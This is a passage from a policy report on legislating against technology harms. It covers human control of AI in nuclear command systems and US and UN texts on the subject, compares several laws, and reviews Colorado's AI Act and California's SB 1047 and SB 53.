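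### What NC3 does and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, computers, communication links and people that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists NC3's functions as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands.

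If missiles were launched at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of their engines soon after launch, and ground radars would pick up the missiles later. Officers would judge whether the signals were real and brief the president, who would choose among options that planners had prepared in advance. Staff would then send a coded order, and launch crews would check that it was genuine before acting on it. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast can take half that or less. After the briefing, the president may have ten minutes or less to decide.

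AI could enter at four points:

- Early warning: a model could sort satellite and radar data and tell an attack from a space launch or a fire.
- Planning: software could pick targets, match weapons to them and draft the options.
- Decision support: a model could summarise a crisis, predict the enemy's next move or recommend a response.
- Launch: a system could fire, or order others to fire, without a human choice.

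Governments are interested mainly in the first three. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reprints a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. American sources discuss better attack assessment and decision support, Chinese ones discuss early warning and missile guidance, and Russian ones discuss fast threat detection, damage prediction and planning for retaliation. None of the uses she lists would let a machine decide to launch, and ORF adds that some Chinese strategists worry about relying too much on AI.

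The Soviet Union came closest to automatic launch in the 1980s, with a system called Perimeter. If leaders switched it on in a crisis, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch the remaining missiles once sensors detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the high command. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, according to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009).

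A government therefore gives up very little by promising that a human will decide, because the promise covers only the last step. A president could read a warning that one model produced, choose from options that another had drafted, and rely on a third to predict how the enemy would respond. This would not break most of the pledges that governments have made, because the president would still have made the decision.

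### Automation bias and decision time

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice, or to notice only what it flags, even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Volunteers in a simple flight simulation watched a set of gauges, some with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to flag problems, people relying on it missed about two in five of these problems, while people with no computer missed almost none. When the computer recommended the wrong action, volunteers followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were accurate.

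These volunteers were not trained officers, but experience doesn't remove the bias. In a related simulator study, airline pilots who saw a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down although their other instruments showed no fire. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without AI advice. People who knew a little about AI trusted it too much, and those who knew more were better calibrated. This finding is a reason to train operators well and to ask whether presidents and prime ministers would get the training.

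A made-up example shows how much the bias could matter. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once in ten years. An officer who checks every alarm against other evidence, and wrongly accepts one false alarm in ten, will pass one up the chain about once a century. If the officer instead accepts six alarms in ten without checking, and checks the rest as carefully as before, the chance of accepting a false alarm rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%, and the officer passes one up about every sixteen years. A human is in the loop in both cases. Real systems have more layers, and a false alarm that reaches the top need not lead to a launch, but each layer helps only if the people in it judge for themselves.

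Past false alarms ended safely because people questioned the warnings. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed them a training scenario. Officers checked the data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because he did not trust the system. Sunlight on high clouds had fooled the sensors. Petrov's distrust was easier to justify because the system was new and had known faults. An officer in 2030 might have a system that has been right for years, which is normally a good reason to believe it.

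It would be hard to establish how well such a system works. No country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so developers have little data for training and testing. RSIS points out that a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could also corrupt the training data, for instance to make the system ignore a particular threat, possibly without anyone noticing until that threat came.

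AI could either lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. If a model does in one minute the analysis that takes officers five, the president gains four minutes, and better analysis could also reduce false alarms. ORF gives this as a main reason states want the technology. But a state that thinks its rival can now decide faster may feel pressure to act first, and its planners may use up the saved minutes. Which effect would be larger is guesswork because the relevant plans are secret. Most of the pressure comes from missile flight times and from plans that let leaders launch before incoming warheads land, and a rule about AI would change neither.

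### The 2022 pledges and the 2023 bill

In a 2022 joint paper for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. That October the Biden administration repeated the idea in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, promising to keep a human "in the loop".

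The word "informing" makes these promises broader than most of the texts that followed, because it covers warnings and advice as well as the order to fire. But neither document explains which actions are critical or what a person in the loop has to do, so an officer with thirty seconds to approve a computer's assessment might meet the requirement.

The next attempt came in April 2023, when Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, all Democrats, joined Representative Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, to introduce the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred federal spending on the use of an autonomous system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to "select or engage targets" for a nuclear launch.

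The Pentagon's own policy already ruled this out, but a later president can drop a policy without asking anyone, whereas a statute stays in force until Congress changes it. The bill's spending ban would also have been legally binding, because officials break the law if they spend money for a purpose Congress has forbidden, but the bill did not pass.

### Section 1638

Congress first legislated on human control of nuclear weapons in December 2024, in Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The AGORA database reproduces the text in its entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

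The first is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion that is not legally binding. Congress described AI as an opportunity to secure communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and model how weapons work without exploding them. It added that "particular care" was needed to keep AI from making the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

The second part is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether in how weapons function, the checking of messages from commanders, or the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive human action is a deliberate physical step, such as two officers each turning a key.

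Congress usually writes "shall not" to forbid something, but here it wrote "should not". The sentence also gives no official a duty. The section doesn't define "compromise" or "safeguards", and it requires no test, certificate or report. Judges and officials may use a statement of policy to interpret other laws, but violating this one has no legal consequences.

The reference to the president protects only human action in carrying out a decision he has already made. The 2022 policy also covered what informs the decision. A lawyer could argue that the "integrity of nuclear safeguards" includes reliable warning, but Congress didn't mention warning or advice in the three routes it listed, and the first part of the section recommends AI for both warning networks and planning.

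The campaign group Encode, which worked on the section with the offices of both armed services committees, welcomed it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, fairly claimed credit by saying there had been no laws on AI in nuclear weapons systems before. But Encode went too far in writing that the measure "will strengthen, rather than compromise, human decision-making", because the section's "should not" wording guarantees nothing. Markey and Lieu, who had asked for a spending ban in 2023, were among the section's champions.

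The votes do not measure support for Section 1638, because members voted on the whole act, which passed the House by 281 to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14. Most House Democrats voted no because of a provision on medical care for the transgender children of service members. The nuclear section appears to have caused no public dispute. It required almost nothing, and few members can have had any reason to ask about its requirements.

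### The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved firmer wording in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. Several members had introduced bills on military AI that spring, after a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans.

According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text would prohibit the use of autonomous systems and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Section 1638 does not impose such a ban. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the proposed ban as part of the committee's first attempt to regulate the technology.

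The draft largely follows a bill by Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, both Democrats, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text. Its nuclear ban is one clause in a set of rules for autonomous weapons. The rules would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, that the military keep records of how systems select targets, and that the department log failures and near misses. The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Coons's office explains that the Coons–Reed bill would require a manual override only until AI systems are about as reliable as crewed ones. The nuclear ban, as Arms Control Today describes it, has no such end point. A reliability threshold would suit nuclear weapons poorly, because reliability would be hard to measure without a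 nuclear war.

The committee did not bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. Eight days before it finished its work, the office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the committee, announced a bill that would have done so (*Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026). If AI picks the targets and drafts the strike options, the president still chooses among them, but he is unlikely to be able to check them in ten minutes.

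There are reasons to be wary of a ban on targeting, though. Gillibrand's bill, U.S. Congress' *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, which is broad enough to include planning software much older than today's models. Better software might also find options that kill fewer civilians, a benefit that Congress mentioned in Section 1638. A ban can also allow exceptions. González, a critic whom Responsible Statecraft quotes, called it misleading to say that such legislation would "prohibit" military AI when officials could still approve uses such as nuclear command and control.

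Even the launch clause is ambiguous. On a wide reading, the military uses AI for the decision whenever a model recommends a strike and the president agrees, so the clause would ban much decision support. On a narrow reading, it bans only a launch that no human chose, which nobody was planning. The committee left out a targeting ban that one of its own members had proposed, which favours the narrow reading.

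The committee approved the whole bill by 18 to 9 in a closed session. The nine opponents included Gillibrand and two other Democrats who had written bills on military AI, Mark Kelly of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The same draft would authorise two new types of theatre-range nuclear weapon and reinforce an existing ban on taking American land-based missiles off high alert. Those missiles are the easiest part of the arsenal for an attacker to destroy on the ground, which is a large part of why a president would have to decide in minutes. The committee thus proposed to keep a machine out of the decision while preserving the conditions that make people depend on machines.

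Whether the nuclear clause becomes law now depends on disputes unrelated to it. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that a July 14 vote to start Senate debate on the bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Eight days later the House passed its own version by 216 to 212. Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports that Democrats in both chambers objected to funding the war in Iran. House Republicans had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed bill on voter identification.

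By August, negotiators from both chambers were holding informal talks, according to MyMilitaryBenefits' *House Passes 2027 NDAA, Senate Next* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to put strong limits on military AI into the final act. In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed only the House bill and no compromise text.

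Section 1638 was therefore still the main nuclear AI provision in the defence acts, and the ban on AI launch decisions was still a proposal. Congress still had time to pass the ban. In 2025 the Senate did not approve the final text of the defence act until December 17, by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. A few committee leaders will probably decide whether the clause survives this year's negotiations, and few voters would notice if it disappeared.

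### The Biden and Xi statement

After their 2022 pledge, American officials asked China and Russia to make a similar one. Paul Dean, a State Department official, repeated the request publicly in May 2024. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The statement mattered partly because China had never before joined the United States in one like it. The two governments were in dispute over trade, Taiwan and computer chips, and China had refused to negotiate limits on its growing arsenal. But the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It omits the 2022 promise about actions that inform that decision, where the two militaries are most interested in AI. The leaders announced the statement in separate official summaries of their meeting and signed nothing. Biden left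 office two months later.

### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly took up the subject a year later. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft on November 6, 2025, by 115 votes to 8, and the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on December 1 by 118 to 9. Both votes had 44 abstentions. In the Assembly, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Of the states that voted yes or no, 93% voted yes, but none of the nine states with nuclear weapons did.

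The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) expresses concern about automation bias, false outputs and "shortened action and response windows". It calls for human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. This covers early warning and planning as well as launch. The resolution also urges nuclear states to publish doctrines "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control, to state that AI will not start decisions on nuclear use by itself, and to tell other governments how they put this into practice, as far as national security allows.

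RSIS summarises the objections that nuclear states gave:

| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the Western states' reason |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out nuclear risks of AI beyond NC3, and ignored differences in how states run their systems and how much they disclose |
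| India, Israel, North Korea | India abstained; the others voted against | None recorded by RSIS |

The Western objection has some basis. The resolution mentions benefits of AI only for verifying and supporting disarmament, and a state that expects AI to prevent false alarms could reasonably want that in the text. But this is a weak reason for a state to vote against a document that quotes its own promise, and the preamble quotes both the 2022 pledge by France and Britain and the American and Chinese statement. Russia's argument would keep the subject among the states least willing to discuss it. Pakistan's complaint about disclosure is stronger, because a smaller nuclear power with less secure forces has more to lose from publishing how its systems work.

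India may have little to hide or defend on human control of nuclear weapons. It told the First Committee in October 2025 that human judgment and oversight were essential in military AI. Writers at ORF want India to modernise its systems, but they see little sign that it will automate its nuclear command soon, because its politicians control the weapons closely.

Nearly all of these governments could have signed a sentence saying that humans must decide. They disagreed about whether to extend that requirement to the rest of the system and whether to explain how they would carry it out. No nuclear state supported the text or the means of achieving the goal.

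American policy had also changed. In 2024 the United States voted for a broader resolution on AI in the military. In 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against the successor, which the Assembly adopted by 167 to 5. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared a system of global governance designed for "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution mainly asked states to discuss the subject and arranged a three-day meeting, so the United States was objecting to where the talks might lead. By then, President Trump had described AI as a race that the United States must win.

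The United States did not attend that meeting, held in Geneva in June 2026. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, many participants stressed that humans must decide on nuclear use. They did not agree on what to do about military AI more generally, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command back on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. That autumn, 163 states backed a separate resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), almost the same number as the year before.

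### A first norm or a way to avoid the details

Most of the texts cover different steps and have different force:

| Text | Steps covered | Force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and American pledge, 2022 | Informing and carrying out a decision | Policy, which a government can change |
| Markey–Lieu–Beyer–Buck bill, 2023 | Launch and selecting targets for it | Never passed |
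| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision | Political statement |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Mainly carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in a US law |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | All of NC3 | Not binding |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Would be binding; not enacted |

A vague principle may be a useful first norm. Governments that distrust each other can agree on it quickly, it gives their officials a shared phrase to build on, and a leader who later handed launch decisions to a machine would have to break a public promise. In one precedent, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and allowed inspections to verify compliance. But American and Soviet negotiators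 had been working on those missiles for years, so the declaration probably helped less than the talks. The five major nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and went on to make nuclear threats.

The American record gives this reading some support. In 2024, Congress expressed an opinion and used the words "should not". By 2026 it had a draft ban, with language that both Republicans and Democrats accepted. Supporters of a first norm would expect this progression. However, the new wording is stricter only about the step that nobody wanted to automate.

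On the other reading, the principle lets governments take credit for human control without specifying or verifying anything. The 118 states that voted for resolution 80/23 asked nuclear states to publish how they would apply their own promises, and none of the nine nuclear states supported the request. According to RSIS, it remains unsettled how to define human control, what counts as oversight, and how to hold anyone accountable when the systems are secret. The Pentagon's general rules on autonomous weapons have similarly required "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining the phrase.

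Governments have some real reason for secrecy, because publishing which sensors use AI would help an enemy fool them. Inspection would not work well either. Inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell what software runs in a command bunker, and operators could reinstall a program after the inspectors left. Unlike a promise to give up weapons, though, a promise not to rely on a faulty warning system is in a state's own interest to keep, since its own false alarm could destroy it. An unverified promise is therefore worth more here than in most arms control. The incentive weakens if leaders come to believe that a rival's machines are faster.

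The second reading is more persuasive about what governments have done so far, but it doesn't follow that a vague principle did harm. It may have done some harm if it made legislators think the problem was solved, and Encode's praise for Section 1638 might have encouraged that belief. There is no evidence that a stronger text was close to passing in 2024 and lost to the weaker one.

States could also make specific commitments without publishing secrets or admitting inspectors. They could promise to keep at least one warning channel that uses no machine learning, so that officers have an independent source to check, as American officers did in 1979. They could drill officers with deliberately wrong advice and tell their own legislatures how often the officers caught it. They could also warn each other about errors, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do in 1971. Each promised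 to notify the other at once if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if an accident risked a nuclear detonation. That agreement did not require inspectors. A version for AI would require each government to decide which failures of its own systems are serious enough to report.

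## What the cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases, politicians agreed on the goal, and no one has reliably measured whether the resulting policy reduced the harm. The cases differ on almost everything else.

| | Child abuse images, 1996 and 2003 | FOSTA, 2018 | State election deepfake laws | South Korea, 2024 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Chatbots and children | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
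| Trigger to vote | 1996: a year from the bill; 2003: a year from the court ruling | Years after the first Backpage lawsuits; three weeks for the combined text | No single trigger in Minnesota; California changed its bill within weeks of a parody | 30 days | 18 months | New York: 20 months from the first lawsuit | No trigger |
| Margin | 370–37, in a spending act; then 400–25 and 98–0 | 388–25 and 97–2 | Minnesota: 131–0 and 66–1; California: 59 of 80 members | 241–0 | 409–2; no Senate objection | New York: 137–0 and 60–0; US Senate committee: 22–0 | UN: 118–9, with 44 abstentions; no separate vote in Congress |
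| Agreement covered | Goal and means; most of the text in 2003 | Goal | Goal; also means in Minnesota | Goal, means and most of the text | Goal and the crime, but not the removal rule | Goal | Goal |
| Who bore the costs, and were they heard? | Film-makers and owners of images; Congress heeded their defenders only in 2003 | Sex workers and small sites; barely | Satirists and platforms; legislators set warnings aside | Offenders, many in their teens; not known | Small platforms and people with lawful posts; barely | Chatbot companies, closely; adults facing age checks, less so | Nuclear states, which wrote their own pledges |
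| Wording (test 1) | Broad, then narrow | Vague until judges narrowed it | Broad in California, narrower in Minnesota | Fairly clear, with gaps | Narrow crime, loose removal rule | Varies; partly vague in New York | Very vague |
| Duty to review | None for the image bans | One narrow audit | None known | None known | None | Yearly audits in California's 2026 law | None binding |
| Courts (test 2) | Lost in 2002; the replacement has mostly survived | Survived in 2023, in narrowed form | Lost in three states; Minnesota undecided | No ruling known | Too early | Too early | Not applicable |
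| Enforcement (test 3) | In use, including against AI images | Rare federal use of the new crime | Little known | Thousands caught, for all online sex crimes | First conviction and seizure | Too early | Nothing to enforce |
| Effect on harm (test 4) | Not measured | Not measured; some sex workers probably less safe | Not measured | Too early; the counts conflict | Too early | Too early | No way to measure it yet |
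| Correction (test 5) | Congress rewrote the law after losing in court | None by Congress | Minnesota amended its law in 2024 | Assembly added undercover policing; gaps remain | None so far | California rewrote a bill after a veto | Firmer US draft, not enacted |

The better results differ from the worse mainly in whether members could still change the wording when they learned of a fault, not in speed or the size of the majority. South Korea's Assembly took thirty days to close gaps that legislators had known about since 2022, and members deleted a disputed word on the day of the vote. Congress had eighteen months between the first American school cases and the final vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but American leaders refused all changes, and a House committee rejected two amendments that would have repaired the text without weakening it.

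The court results partly reflect how American courts treat speech. Five of the seven cases involve US laws that restrict speech, which American judges review unusually strictly. A law elsewhere could have the same faults and never lose in court.

### Four conditions for a good result

Seven cases can't prove that any condition produces good laws, but a case that doesn't fit can weaken the claim that one does.

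Agreement on the means should help, because legislators who have settled on a method don't need to hide their differences in the wording. The chatbot bills support this idea, since they propose rival methods and Congress has passed none of them. FOSTA fits too, since dozens of House members voted against combining its two methods and then for the result. The 1996 law on child abuse images doesn't fit, because nearly everyone in Congress accepted its ban on realistic computer-made images, and the Supreme Court rejected that ban. Minnesota's legislators likewise agreed to ban election deepfakes, although judges have struck down laws with similar aims in other states. Agreement on the means makes a law easier to pass but is weak evidence that the means will work.

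Hearing from the people a law would harm should expose its faults, but lawmakers do not always act on what they hear. Sex workers had almost no say in FOSTA, and it probably harmed them most. Congress heard the main objection to the 1996 law from a leading scholar and passed the law anyway. California's legislative staff warned that platforms could not easily apply the rules on election deepfakes, and the legislature still passed them. Critics changed a text when someone with the power to stop it took their side: the Supreme Court in 2002, Cory Booker in 2024, and Gavin Newsom in 2025, when he vetoed California's first attempt to restrict companion chatbots for children.

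Two cases show that giving the regulated parties a say can also leave rules with little substance. Google helped draft state chatbot bills, and several of them exempted chatbots built into larger services. The nuclear states wrote the pledges that bind them, and those pledges require very little of them.

Of the four conditions, building on rules that courts have already tested has the best record, at least for survival in court. The 2003 law relied on existing exceptions for obscenity and for offers of illegal goods. The crime created by the TAKE IT DOWN Act resembles state laws that several supreme courts had upheld. Problems arose when legislators borrowed only part of a tested rule. California's AB 2839 took its "malice" standard from defamation law but dropped the requirement of actual harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took its removal system from copyright law but left out the right to answer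 a complaint.

FOSTA is the exception, because "promote" and "facilitate" were already familiar words in federal criminal law, yet judges took five years to decide what they meant. Tested wording can also fail to cover a new harm, as when the TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of an intimate image did not cover the bikini pictures Grok produced.

The last condition is that someone must review the law and repair it. FOSTA had a mandated review, but Congress did not act on the findings. South Korea and Minnesota amended their laws without any known requirement to review them. Among these cases, the most thorough corrections followed a defeat that left the old text unusable, as in 2002 and after Newsom's veto. Such a defeat puts much more pressure on legislators than a review they can ignore.

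### Colorado's AI Act

Cases chosen for their wide agreement can't show what agreement causes. If contested laws have the same faults, agreement didn't cause them. Colorado and California offer the best comparisons in the United States.

Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive state law on AI in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a large part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Companies that build or use these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful bias in an automated decision. The official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows votes of 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. Both votes came on May 8, four weeks after the bill's introduction, so open conflict did not slow the drafting.

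Governor Jared Polis disliked the bill but signed it, counting on its late start date of February 2026 to leave "ample time" for improvements, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Almost at once, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, promised in a joint letter to revise it.

Revising it took two years. Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat who leads the state Senate's majority, dropped his bill to fix it in 2025 because few of those involved supported it. Two competing bills failed that August, mainly over who should be liable when a system discriminates, and legislators could agree only to move the start date to the end of June 2026. In October Polis held closed meetings with business, technology, labour, education and civil rights representatives. They agreed unanimously on a framework the following March, according to *Working group reaches consensus on fixes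 to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) in The Sum & Substance, a news site that the state's Chamber of Commerce publishes.

A lawsuit added pressure in April 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act, arguing among other things that key provisions were too vague and that the Act burdened interstate commerce. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the federal Justice Department then joined the case, contending that the Act "compels discrimination". On April 27 the judge granted a joint request from xAI and the state to pause enforcement. Legislators introduced the replacement bill four days later and completed its passage on May 12, with combined votes of 91 to 7.

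| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Tell people when a system "materially influences" a major decision about them |
| Paperwork | Impact assessments, yearly reviews, reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Technical documents from the builder to the user of a system; records kept for three years |
| After a refusal | Notice, correction of wrong data, and an appeal to a human if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
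| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after a 60-day chance to fix the problem (until 2030) |
| Start | February 2026, later June 2026; it never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

The replacement is clearer in several places. It divides fault between the company that built a system and the company that used it, the question that sank the 2025 bills. It also defines human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the evidence, and may not simply defer to the machine. Governments have not defined human control of nuclear weapons this precisely. But the replacement also introduces a new vague phrase, "commercially reasonable".

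The replacement also protects people less. It drops the bias assessments and a diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative, called the bill nowhere near enough but voted for it because some regulation was better than none, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. The state labour federation unsuccessfully asked sponsors to remove the 60-day grace period. The federation's director says in The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* that the bill "may be the best we can do right now".

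The argument has since moved to the attorney general's rules, which the law requires by January 1, 2027, the day its duties begin. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between final rules and enforcement. He objected that the state had offered only a non-binding promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and had not estimated compliance costs. EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to start on time, two years and seven months after Polis signed the first version.

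### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047, by Democratic State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to adopt safety protocols against catastrophes, submit them to the attorney general, and be able to shut the models down. The attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). An early version passed the state Senate by 32 to 1 in May 2024. Technology companies and several members of Congress then campaigned against the bill, and the Assembly passed an amended text by only 48 to 16.

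Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

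Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), covers transparency, outside risk assessment, whistleblower protection, and the reporting of harmful incidents. Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto. A developer that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and which earns over $500 million a year with its affiliates, must publish and follow its methods for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

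The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the concessions Wiener made to reduce opposition after the committee approved an earlier text 10 to 0. He dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept companies' assessments of models they use internally out of public view. The attorney general also lost the power to update the definitions. The state's technology department will instead recommend changes every year, beginning by January 2027, but the legislature must adopt any change itself, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

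SB 53 lost support in the Senate as it expanded. Senators passed it 37 to 0 when it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After Wiener added the disclosure duties and then trimmed them, the final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The last stage was also rushed, with the final amendments dated September 5 and the Senate vote on September 13. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

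The new law also did not answer the objection in Newsom's veto message. It still selects models by computing power and adds a high revenue threshold, so a dangerous small model is no better covered than before. Covering the wrong models matters less now because the law mostly requires disclosure, which places little burden on a developer it wrongly includes.

### What the fights changed

Conflict improved the texts where opponents had asked who was responsible for what. It weakened them where the protection itself was expensive, as with Colorado's bias assessments and California's audits. It also took time. Nobody can say whether the weakening was a loss in Colorado, because the 2024 Act never took effect and there was no chance to see whether its assessments would have reduced discrimination.

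The opponents in both states were mostly companies and their trade associations. They had lawyers, could threaten to leave, and in Colorado had the Justice Department on their side. Opposition of this kind exposes the faults that hurt people with the means to fight. It would not necessarily have exposed the worst faults of FOSTA or of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule, which mostly hurt people with little influence.

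Colorado's replacement law is also hard to classify as contested or uncontested. It passed in eight days of floor and committee work, by a margin similar to those in the seven cases. But before that, groups that each had something to lose bargained for six months over how to achieve its goals. A wide margin and quick passage therefore don't show whether legislators negotiated a law or merely accepted it.

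This comparison is also biased, because the contested efforts in Colorado and California became law, while most contested AI bills in Congress have failed. Anyone who prefers debate to quick agreement has to count those failures too.

### What delay costs victims

South Korean legislators knew by 2022 that watching a sexual deepfake of somebody was legal, but the Assembly did not ban it until 2024. In between, the number of deepfake videos sent to the media regulator rose more than sixfold. An earlier ban might have prevented some of this. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law almost eight months after Booker's objection, though House leaders caused most of the delay. In Colorado, people whom a biased system turned down could still use older discrimination laws but had no right to learn that a system had been involved.

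Suppose, as a made-up example, that a law would prevent 20% of some harm for ten years. Pausing for three months to examine the text would forgo 20% of three months' harm, or 0.6 months' worth. If the pause has a one-in-ten chance of finding a change that raises the law's effect from 20% to 30%, the expected gain is 10% of 10% of 120 months' harm, or 1.2 months' worth. The pause is worth taking in this example because even a small improvement would last for years.

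But a pause can also kill a bill. With these figures, a pause does more harm than good if it raises the chance of that by more than 2.5 percentage points. FOSTA's sponsors refused amendments for this reason, and the DEFIANCE Act's stall in the House suggests that their fear was reasonable. The example leaves out side effects that a pause might also prevent, such as the removal of lawful posts. It also treats all harms as equal, although a better law next year does nothing for a girl whose classmates are sharing fake nudes of her this week.

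So there is a good case for tools that let a legislature act now and look again later.

### Sunset clauses

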